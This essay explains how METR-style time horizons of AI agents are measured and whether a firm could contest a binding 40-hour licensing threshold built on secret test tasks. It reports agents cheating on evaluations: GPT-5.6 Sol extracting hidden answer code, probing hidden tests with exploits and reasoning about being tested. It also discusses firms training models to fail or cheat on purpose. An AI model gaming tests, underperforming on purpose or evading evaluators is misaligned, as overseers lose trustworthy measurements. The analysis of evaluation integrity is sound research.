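# Secret test tasks and a developer's right to contest a binding measurement of AI agent time horizon

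## How an agent's time horizon is measured and how the result could bind a firm

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, write and test code, read files, and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Describing an agent's capability has always been awkward, because a score of 62% on a benchmark means little to a reader who does not know the benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a unit that outsiders can understand, the length of time a task takes a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human completion time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

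A 50% time horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A legislature could write time horizon into a statute and require a licence for any agent whose horizon exceeds a set number of hours. The regulator would have reason to keep its test tasks secret, since a developer can train a model on tasks it has seen, but a developer whose product the result restricts would have a legal claim to examine the evidence and answer it. How much of the secret material the developer needs to do so depends on how the time horizon is measured.

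### Building the tasks and timing people

Each task in this method consists of instructions, a computing environment, a scoring rule and a human completion time. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 of them into a task suite, the full set of tasks used to calculate one time horizon. The shortest 66 take people between one and 30 seconds; one is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 or so come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take from a minute to about 30 hours. A mid-length HCAST task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and a long one is to make a tool that tests trading strategies much faster (eight hours). The rest are research engineering problems from the RE-Bench collection, all rated at eight hours.

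Many tasks belong to task families, whose tasks are so similar that seeing one reveals something about the others. For example, making a 3-by-3 crossword and making a 5-by-5 crossword are in the same family. An agent that can do one can usually do the other, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, which makes a family of four count as two tasks.

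The human completion time normally comes from a human baseline. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, put them in the same computing environment as the agents, recorded their screens and audio to deter cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people finish in four hours and nine hours, the task counts as six hours long. METR excludes failed attempts from this calculation, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable baseline and relied on its researchers' estimates.

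These people were new to each task, which affects how to interpret their times. When METR timed work on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer work, a 40-hour task would take someone who already knew the project roughly two to eight hours.

### Running the agent and marking the runs

Next the tester connects the model to a harness (METR calls it a "scaffold"), the software that gives the model its tools and runs it as an agent. The choice of harness can change the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that two of five models scored significantly higher on METR's old testing platform than on its replacement, which METR took as a sign that the two were somewhat sensitive to the harness. To give each model a fair chance, METR first runs it on a small development set of tasks, where staff choose a harness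 and fix failures unrelated to ability. METR then runs the agent on a separate, larger test set.

The agent attempts every task six times (eight in the 2025 paper). Each attempt, called a run, has a cap on time and on the amount of text the model may process. A transcript records what the agent did. The thousand or so runs should in theory take a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need fixing, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

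Each run is then scored as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. Where a task yields a graded score, such as how far the agent reduced a model's error, METR sets a pass threshold that represents human performance. For the eight-hour research problems, the threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that gets most of the way to the threshold receives the same fail as one that did nothing.

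Agents sometimes pass a task by cheating, which means exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the task's rules, for instance by tampering with the program that checks the answer. METR searches for cheating runs with language models, with keyword searches and by hand. Several human reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. The earlier steps of the measurement are largely mechanical, but this one depends on people's judgment of what counts as cheating, and the transcripts they read to make that judgment disclose the secret tasks.

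### From passes and failures to a number of hours

METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent passes a task, t is the task's human completion time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, which is why h is the horizon. The human times and the agent's passes and failures are the data, and a computer searches for the h and β that make those data most probable.

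A toy suite shows the arithmetic. Suppose it has ten tasks that take people 10 hours and ten that take 160 hours, all with equal weight, and an agent attempts each six times. It passes 48 of the 60 runs on the shorter tasks (80%) and 12 of the 60 on the longer ones (20%). Since σ(1.386) is 0.8 and σ(−1.386) is 0.2, the best curve satisfies two equations:

β(log h − log 10) = 1.386

β(log h − log 160) = −1.386

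Adding the two equations gives 2 log h = log 10 + log 160, so the agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the square root of 1,600, or 40 hours. Subtracting them gives β = 1. The suite contains no 40-hour task, so the figure is interpolated from the curve between two clusters of results. Suppose reviewers reclassify six of the twelve long passes as cheating runs, which might be every run of a single task. The success rate at 160 hours falls to 10%, and the refitted horizon is about 29 hours.

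The same curve yields a horizon at any other success rate p. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). For the toy agent, the 80% horizon is 40 × ¼, or 10 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real agents show gaps of about that size. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%.

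An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still pass some of them every time and fail others every time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR attaches a 95% confidence interval to each horizon. It resamples the data at random thousands of times (task families first, then tasks, then runs), refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizon estimates. Writing for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors said that these intervals had historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, and further for the newest models. The intervals also assume that the curve has the right shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time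 horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. This is one of several grounds on which a firm might dispute a fit.

### The suites of 2026

METR has had to add longer tasks to its suite as agents have improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks that drove the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In January 2026 METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and altered 53, generally because a description had confused people, a task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only five of those 31, and the lengths of the rest are estimates.

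The change of suite altered the results for unchanged models. GPT-5's measured horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a GPT-4 version from 2023 fell 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise, and most of the new figures lie within the old confidence intervals. Such shifts are tolerable in research on long-run trends but more serious for a legal limit, because a 55% rise would move an agent from 30 hours to 46. A horizon depends on both the agent and the suite, so a legal limit in hours is not really fixed unless the statute also specifies the suite.

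Within weeks, the new version was also becoming too easy to measure the best models well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the model was close to saturating it. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. The suite therefore could not have supported a 40-hour limit.

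METR published longer tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far beyond those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates.

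Some of the open-ended tasks have no automatic scoring rule. In one, models design an AI evaluation for METR's researchers, and METR's staff judge the designs. They found none good enough to use. If a regulator counted such tasks towards a time horizon, a firm that contested its score would be disputing a grader's opinion.

A week-long time horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't mean that an agent can do a week of ordinary office work. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models do worse on the jobs its own employees give them than on METR's original, easily checked tasks. The investor Ramez Naam, whose figures Faisal cites, used company data to estimate that real-world horizons at 80% success were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. A legislature might still want to limit the test figure as a rough sign of what an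 agent could do in favourable conditions, but it should know that the figure doesn't measure performance in ordinary work.

### The 40-hour rule

METR's figures are not legally binding. METR tests the models it has time for, sometimes out of curiosity, and skips others. Many developers have promised in their safety policies to base their precautions on measured capabilities, but a firm can rewrite its own policy. With a binding measurement, the test result by itself triggers a legal duty, a restriction or a refusal of permission.

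A hypothetical rule might require a licence for any agent with a measured 50% time horizon of at least 40 hours, or one working week. The developer would give the regulator access to its model, and the regulator would run its secret test suite. If the fitted curve gave a horizon of 41 hours rather than 39, the firm would need a licence even if the agent had never done anything alarming, because the horizon would be the only criterion. The firm could therefore dispute only the measurement, whereas if the law told officials to weigh the horizon alongside other evidence, it could accept the measurement and argue about how dangerous the agent is.

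Even a rule this short leaves open whether the central estimate or one end of the interval counts. Suppose the interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. If the law uses the central estimate, the duty begins at 40 hours. A cautious legislature might use the upper end, and then an agent with an estimate of 20 hours needs a licence. If the regulator has to be confident that the agent is over the line, it uses the lower end, and the duty begins only at an estimate of about 80 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would go from 20 to 80 hours in about seven months. A firm that wins a challenge may free its present model from the duty, but that model's successor will probably cross the line within the year.

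Lawyers discuss the firm's position in terms of due process in the United States and rights of defence in the European Union. Due process means that the government may not take away a person's liberty or property without fair procedure, which includes at least notice of the case and a chance to answer it before a neutral decision-maker. Rights of defence similarly allow someone facing an adverse decision to learn the case against them, see the file (subject to protection for confidential material), and respond before the authority decides. Courts apply their own legal tests to decide how much disclosure each requires when the evidence is a secret test.

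Four parties have a stake in the answer. The regulator needs a test suite that will still work on the next model, and the tested firm wants to know whether the figure of 41 is right. Rival firms will face the same tasks, so they lose if the first firm learns the contents by suing or if an error in the suite goes uncorrected. The public is at risk if a dangerous agent avoids licensing, and it misses out if a mistaken figure holds back a useful product. It will normally see neither the tasks nor the transcripts.

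## What secrecy protects and how tasks leak during testing

A regulator that won't show its tasks to the firm it has just tested needs to explain what harm showing them would do. If it showed them, a model might memorise the solutions, its developer might train it on similar tasks, or the model might recognise the test and behave differently.

The 40-hour rule changes who gains from such distortions. Research on contamination, meaning test material that ends up in training data, developed around public leaderboards, where developers want high scores. Under a licensing rule, an accidental leak could make a firm's agent look more capable than it is and force the firm to get a licence it shouldn't need. A firm that wanted to cheat would probably train its model to fail the tasks it knew about while leaving the model's other abilities alone. But long horizons still impress customers and investors,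 so the regulator has to guard against scores that are too high as well as too low.

### Memorised solutions

A language model learns by predicting text, and it can memorize some passages almost word for word. If those passages include a task and its solution, the model can recall the answer without working it out.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems taken from open-source projects, provides good evidence of leakage. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. Models that had been trained on a problem were also more likely to solve it. Some of the benchmark's hidden tests check details that the problem description leaves out, and a model that has memorized the fix can supply them.

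To look for memorised material, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had each problem's description, fix and tests, and varied its prompts over 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model graded the responses, and another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. One problem concerned a login function that queried a database even when nobody had supplied a username. Given a snippet of the description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix, including the class and method names and the new condition.

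This shows that models memorise published tasks, but not how much of a rising score comes from memory. OpenAI at first recommended a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models improved a great deal over that period, but the tasks were also available to train on throughout, so a regulator can't tell from the rise alone how much of it was real improvement.

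### Training on similar tasks

A developer that obtains a leaked task can reword it, or commission a hundred close variants, and train on those instead of the original. The usual contamination checks look for matching text and would miss this.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training items that are equivalent to a test item but worded differently. They searched the whole post-training dataset of Olmo 3, an open model, for such duplicates, then fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on natural and synthetic ones. Scores rose on the same benchmark, even for items with no duplicate in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded items could raise scores on those unduplicated items at least as much as exact copies did.

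If the same is true of agent tasks, a firm that obtained a third of the regulator's suite could distort its result on the other two thirds, and the regulator couldn't fix this just by dropping the exposed tasks. Releasing old tasks that resemble the ones still in use carries the same risk. But the experiments used open models fine-tuned on benchmark items, and a task that takes a person a week may be harder to learn from a paraphrase than those items were.

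*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from late 2025, argued that a developer needs only the published task descriptions to do this. At the time, METR's suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours, the range where the best models were improving. The paper on the HCAST collection describes each task and gives its length. Many tasks in that range are cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises. A developer could read the list, generate synthetic examples or buy similar tasks from a data vendor, and add them to its training mix. With so few tasks in the range, passing one or two more would noticeably lengthen the measured horizon.

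The post did not accuse any firm of doing this deliberately. Developers have commercial reasons to train on programming and cybersecurity anyway, so they could raise their measured horizons without meaning to.

METR staff and others replied in the comments. One METR employee showed that the exponential growth in horizons did not depend on using a logistic curve. Another commenter agreed that individual measurements were noisy and "very gameable", but argued that six years of data and similar trends in other datasets supported the overall pattern. One of the original paper's authors put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his list of reasons people overrate time horizons.

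These replies are a reasonable defence of the trend, but they don't help much with the 40-hour rule, which depends on one agent's result.

Experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues give a better reason to doubt the forum post, because fine-tuning on items that were similar in topic but not equivalent produced no such gain. A one-line description such as "a cybersecurity contest" therefore probably gives away little, unlike one detailed enough to rebuild the task. Bank regulators have similarly debated how much they can publish about their stress tests before banks game them.

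Targeted training may not make the result wrong. If a firm trains its agent on thousands of cybersecurity problems and the agent becomes good at cybersecurity, the test has measured a real ability. The error comes when the law treats that ability as a sign of what the agent can do in other fields.

### Recognising the test

A model that has seen the regulator's tasks, or transcripts of earlier tests, may recognize the tasks when it is tested. It could then put in less effort than it would in ordinary use, or look for weaknesses in the scoring.

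METR (2026) reported in June on its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given it access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". It also detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness. METR warned that much less bad behaviour in future models might mean only that they had learned to avoid detection.

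METR did not estimate how much this awareness changed the model's time horizon. Most of the tasks in that suite were private, so secrecy evidently does not stop a model from reasoning about being tested. A self-contained job with precise instructions and an automatic scoring rule looks like a test even to a model that has never seen it. Secrecy can, however, prevent a model from recognising a particular task, which it would need to do if its developer had trained it to fail that task. The risk that a model recognises it is being tested is therefore a weaker argument for secrecy than the risk of memorisation or training on close copies.

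### Why the longest tasks matter most

Disclosing a long task does more damage than disclosing a short one because long tasks are scarce. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR rated only five of its 228 tasks at 16 hours or more, so it considers measurements in that range unreliable.

The short tasks can't make up for the shortage of long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of its attempts at the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes. According to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, this adds almost no information about its horizon. A reply to the post conceded that the lack of long tasks was a "real problem" and said more were on the way.

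A toy suite shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it has a hundred 10-hour tasks and five 160-hour tasks, all with equal weight, and the agent attempts each six times. It passes 80% of its runs on the shorter tasks and 20% on the longer ones (6 of 30), which gives a horizon of 40 hours. Now suppose the agent has memorised the solution to one long task that it would otherwise have failed every time. It passes 12 of the 30 long runs, or 40%, and the curve has to satisfy:

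β(log h − log 10) = 1.386

β(log h − log 160) = −0.405

The solution is β ≈ 0.65 and h ≈ 85 hours, so one exposed task has more than doubled the agent's measured horizon. If the agent had instead memorised a 10-hour task that it used to fail every time, its success rate on the shorter tasks would have risen from 80% to 81% and its horizon from 40 hours to about 41.

A firm can just as easily cheat to lower its agent's measured horizon. If the firm trains the agent to fail three of the six long runs it would have passed, the horizon drops from 40 hours to 29 and the firm no longer needs a licence.

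Adding long tasks reduces the problem. With ten 160-hour tasks in the toy suite, memorising one would raise the horizon to 56 hours rather than 85. METR's real results also became more precise when it added long tasks in January 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. A regulator would have to keep adding long tasks as agents improved.

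### METR's comparison of public and private tasks

METR's own suite is only partly secret. The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public: one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, and all five RE-Bench research problems. Each public listing includes a request that developers not train on the material.

In March 2026 METR recalculated its results without the public tasks. For most models, the 50% time horizon moved by no more than 5–10% in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. At the 80% success level the differences were generally larger, and many recent models did somewhat worse without the public tasks.

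To find out what was behind the drop, METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not already passed every time:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Local research question (HCAST) | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
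| Programming contests in Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embeddings (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |

Four of the five improvements are on RE-Bench tasks, which all count as eight hours long. Training on those tasks would probably produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. In these tasks the agent has to optimise something, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimisation tasks. METR concluded that the scores seemed legitimate and that the drop probably showed how much a handful of tasks can affect a result.

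METR's explanation is probably right, but the comparison can't confirm it. All the RE-Bench tasks are public, so removing the public tasks also removes a whole type of work that the model excels at. The memorisation checks might have missed training on reworded versions of the tasks, and outsiders can't easily verify Anthropic's denial.

The small differences for other models also don't show that those models are free of contamination. If training on public tasks also raises scores on private tasks from the same collection, as the experiments on reworded items suggest it might, the gap between public and private scores will understate the contamination. A regulator that wanted to use this gap as evidence would do better to build all its tasks first and then choose at random which ones to publish. The public and private tasks would then differ only by chance, so a large gap would be harder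 to attribute to differences between the tasks.

For a firm near the legal limit, the size of the change might matter more than its cause. METR considers it reasonable to calculate a horizon from private tasks alone. A 40% reduction would lower an agent's horizon from 60 hours to 36, so the choice between two reasonable methods could determine whether the agent needs a licence.

### The firm's servers

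Even if the regulator never publishes a task, it may have to send the whole suite to the firm to test the model. Developers usually keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on computers they control. Testers reach the model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it text and receive its output. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, and its September observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 were also based on API access (METR, 2026).

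The harness sends the task's instructions to the firm's servers, and the model returns an action, such as a command to open a file. The harness carries out the command and sends back the file's contents so the model can choose its next step. By the end of the run, the firm's servers have handled the instructions, everything the agent opened and everything it wrote. A firm that logs this traffic has a nearly complete copy of each task and six attempts at solving it.

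The scoring rule and the expected answer should stay with the tester, but agents sometimes find them. In one task, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. When an agent reads such material during an API test, it passes through the developer's servers.

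As a precaution, METR requires zero data retention when it tests open-source models on its private tasks through a hosting company. Under this arrangement, the company processes the text but doesn't store it. For models that aren't yet public, METR sets up access controls with the developer.

Zero data retention depends on trust, because a tester using an API can't see what the firm stores. A regulator could run a partial check by inventing a decoy task, sending it to only one firm, and probing that firm's next model for the details, much as OpenAI probed for SWE-bench fixes. This might catch a firm that trained on raw logs, but it would probably miss one that rewrote the tasks first.

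European law now allows a regulator to have the logging turned off. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission, the EU's executive, evaluates general-purpose AI models. Article 2(3) lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access to the model, "to the extent necessary" to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The Commission doesn't have to use this power, and the provider still turns the logging off itself. The Commission can also request the model's weights or access to the infrastructure that hosts it. If the Commission ran the model on its own computers, the firm wouldn't see the tasks, but it would have to trust the Commission with its most valuable asset.

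Turning off the logs deprives the firm of its own record of the test. Suppose the regulator reports a horizon of 41 hours, and the firm suspects that the regulator tested the wrong version of the model or that the reviewers missed several cheating runs. The firm could have checked this in its own logs, but without them it has to rely on the regulator's transcripts, which contain the secret tasks.

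The firm may still be able to keep some records. It could log the model version, the time and length of each request, and any error codes, which would help it spot a technical fault and would reveal little about the tasks. It could also store a cryptographic hash of each exchange, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text but doesn't allow the firm to reconstruct it. If the regulator later produced a transcript, someone with permission to read it could check it against the fingerprints. Article 2(3) is broad enough to cover these records too, since they track the Commission's access, but the firm could argue from the words "to the extent necessary" that it should be allowed to keep them.

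## What can be wrong in a result and what a firm must see to prove it

A firm whose agent measures 41 hours escapes the licensing duty if it can show that the figure is 3% too high. Most known errors in time horizons are much larger than that. But some make an agent look less capable than it is, and a firm facing an upper limit has no reason to mention those.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it was worried about missing a dangerous ability, so it checked for ways in which it might have underestimated the model. A firm contesting a binding measurement would search the same data for passes that the agent didn't deserve and for tasks that were easier than their rated length. (Chance also moves results, but the remedy for that is to test again.)

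### Faulty tasks

A task is faulty if its instructions are ambiguous or its scoring rule scores work incorrectly. METR removed 15 tasks in January 2026 and revised another 53, so it had dropped or changed 40% of its original suite less than a year after publishing the first results. It changed the definition of 27 of the revised tasks, the human completion time for 13, and both for the other 13. A regulator's first suite would probably need as much repair.

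Many faults make a task too hard. METR's staff read failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed the agent could do something its setup didn't allow. Removing those seven raised the model's horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The same percentage increase would raise a 32-hour horizon to 41 hours. METR called the procedure "highly biased" because staff had looked only at failures. A firm subject to an upper limit would have the opposite bias and look only at passes.

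Some faults are trivial to fix once someone notices them. METR (2026) found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It noticed this because it was reading transcripts from tasks where one harness had done far worse than another.

Audits of public coding benchmarks have found faults in both directions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, based on their instructions, the models' attempts and the tests that grade them. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed twice. AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 as broken, and experienced engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. The two reviews therefore disagreed about at least 49 tasks, even though the reviewers had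 full access to them.

Most of these faults lower a model's score, because the tests demand details that the instructions don't mention or the instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour. A firm contesting a result under the 40-hour rule would be helped by tests that check too little, since these raise the score by passing incomplete solutions. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. A firm would want to discuss only those tasks.

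*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the problem description never gave, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. An engineer can see this fault at once by comparing the description with the tests, but could not tell it from a hard problem with only a table of results.

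A firm that has task-level results can still look for signs of error. If weaker agents regularly pass a task rated at 100 hours, its scoring rule may be too lenient or its rating too high. Someone has to read the task and its scoring rule to find out which.

### Wrong human times

Errors in human completion times directly change the result, because the horizon formula depends only on the ratio between h and t. If every task is rated 10% too long, the horizon comes out 10% too high. If only the long tasks are misrated, the effect is smaller but still considerable. In the toy suite with ten 10-hour tasks and ten 160-hour tasks, the agent had a horizon of 40 hours. If the long tasks actually take people 80 hours, its horizon is the square root of 800, or about 28 hours.

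Errors of that size are common. METR compared the times of different people who had completed the same task and found that about 20% of single timings were off from the task's estimated true length by more than a factor of three. About 20% of researchers' estimates, which METR uses for most of its long tasks, were off by more than a factor of four.

Timing more people would help. Under METR's noise model, the average of four successful timings would be within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time. For a 160-hour task, a regulator would have to pay for at least 640 hours of skilled work, and more if some people fail. A regulator with dozens of such tasks will be tempted to estimate their lengths instead.

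METR expects these errors to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models, because the tasks rated longest tend to be ones that raters overestimated. To estimate the effect, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no noise. This reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60% for the best models. In a cruder check, METR capped task ratings at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

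A firm could also dispute the conventions for turning people's attempts into a task length, but that might backfire by raising its measured horizon. One of the METR paper's main authors estimated that replacing the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%. METR leaves out failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone gives up after 12 hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. Counting such attempts raised horizons by 28–47% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

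The regulator could release how long each person took, with failures and estimates marked, without revealing much about the tasks. The firm would then know which ratings depend on one person or on a guess. That might be enough to cast doubt on a result of 41 hours. But someone has to see a particular task, and probably do it, to show that it takes 80 hours rather than 160.

### Cheating runs and GPT-5.6 Sol

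METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the clearest case of a scoring decision that determines the result. The model cheated so often that its horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating runs. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Licence under the 40-hour rule? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
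| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Yes |

The last column uses the central estimate. If the statute used the upper end of the interval instead, the model would need a licence even with its cheating runs counted as failures. If it used the lower end, excluding those runs would be enough to exempt the model.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the problem to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A regulator applying the 40-hour rule couldn't rely on such evidence, because the time horizon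 is the rule's only criterion.

The toy suite shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose the agent passes 80% of its runs on the ten 10-hour tasks. On five of the 160-hour tasks it cheats in all 30 runs, and on the other five it honestly passes 12 runs out of 30. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate on the long tasks is 12 out of 60, or 20%, and its horizon is 40 hours. If the regulator drops them, the rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%, and the horizon is about 85 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 42 out of 60, or 70%, and the curve has to satisfy:

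β(log h − log 10) = 1.386

β(log h − log 160) = 0.847

The solution is β ≈ 0.19 and h ≈ 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work. The agent now does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, so the curve is nearly flat and doesn't fall to 50% until far beyond the longest task in the suite. A result like this shows only that the suite, as scored, is too easy for the agent.

Counting cheating runs as failures is METR's standard practice, and I think the easiest to defend, since the agent did not do the task.

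Counting runs in which the agent cheated as failures may understate its ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to finish honestly. Dropping those runs avoids having to guess whether it could, but probably introduces a bias. If an agent cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest, the remaining runs are mostly on easier tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping them also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

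A horizon of 270 hours calculated by counting cheating runs as successes has no clear meaning. The human completion time is for solving the task as intended, and nobody timed people at finding the flaw. Someone worried about dangerous agents might still prefer to count these runs, on the grounds that finding a flaw in a test takes skill.

Developers normally have reason to play down their models' cheating, but under the 40-hour rule a firm gains from every run that reviewers reclassify as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would avoid a licence because its many cheating runs counted as failures. A developer could even train a model to cheat conspicuously during tests. The regulator has some control over this, since METR believes prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. The statute could also declare a measurement void when the three treatments of cheating runs put the agent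 on different sides of the limit.

A few runs can change a result substantially. In the evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor searched 385 runs and flagged 27. METR's reviewers decided that 14 of these, fewer than 4% of all runs, were cheating and marked them as failures. This cut the horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. A firm in OpenAI's position under the 40-hour rule would ask the reviewers to reconsider the other 13 flagged runs.

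It would also look for cheating that the monitor had missed. The monitor caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models, but that figure doesn't measure how well it detects unfamiliar kinds.

To argue about a flagged run, the firm needs to know what the agent did and what the instructions allowed, and the transcript normally contains both. To find missed cheating, it needs transcripts of runs that passed, especially on long tasks. These are among the regulator's most sensitive records because they contain working solutions. The regulator could first release the horizon under each of the three treatments and the number of reclassified runs for each task. If all three horizons were on the same side of 40 hours, the parties would not need to argue about the flagged runs.

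### A poor harness or a small token budget

A harness that suits a model badly will make the model's measured horizon too low. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of less than an hour in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's harness. The comparison was rough because METR could not run both harnesses on exactly the same tasks.

A later comparison found much smaller differences. METR tested GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and neither horizon differed significantly from the one in METR's default harness. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended its runs by offering more help, although no user was present. Products designed for conversation may not bring out a model's best work when it has to work alone.

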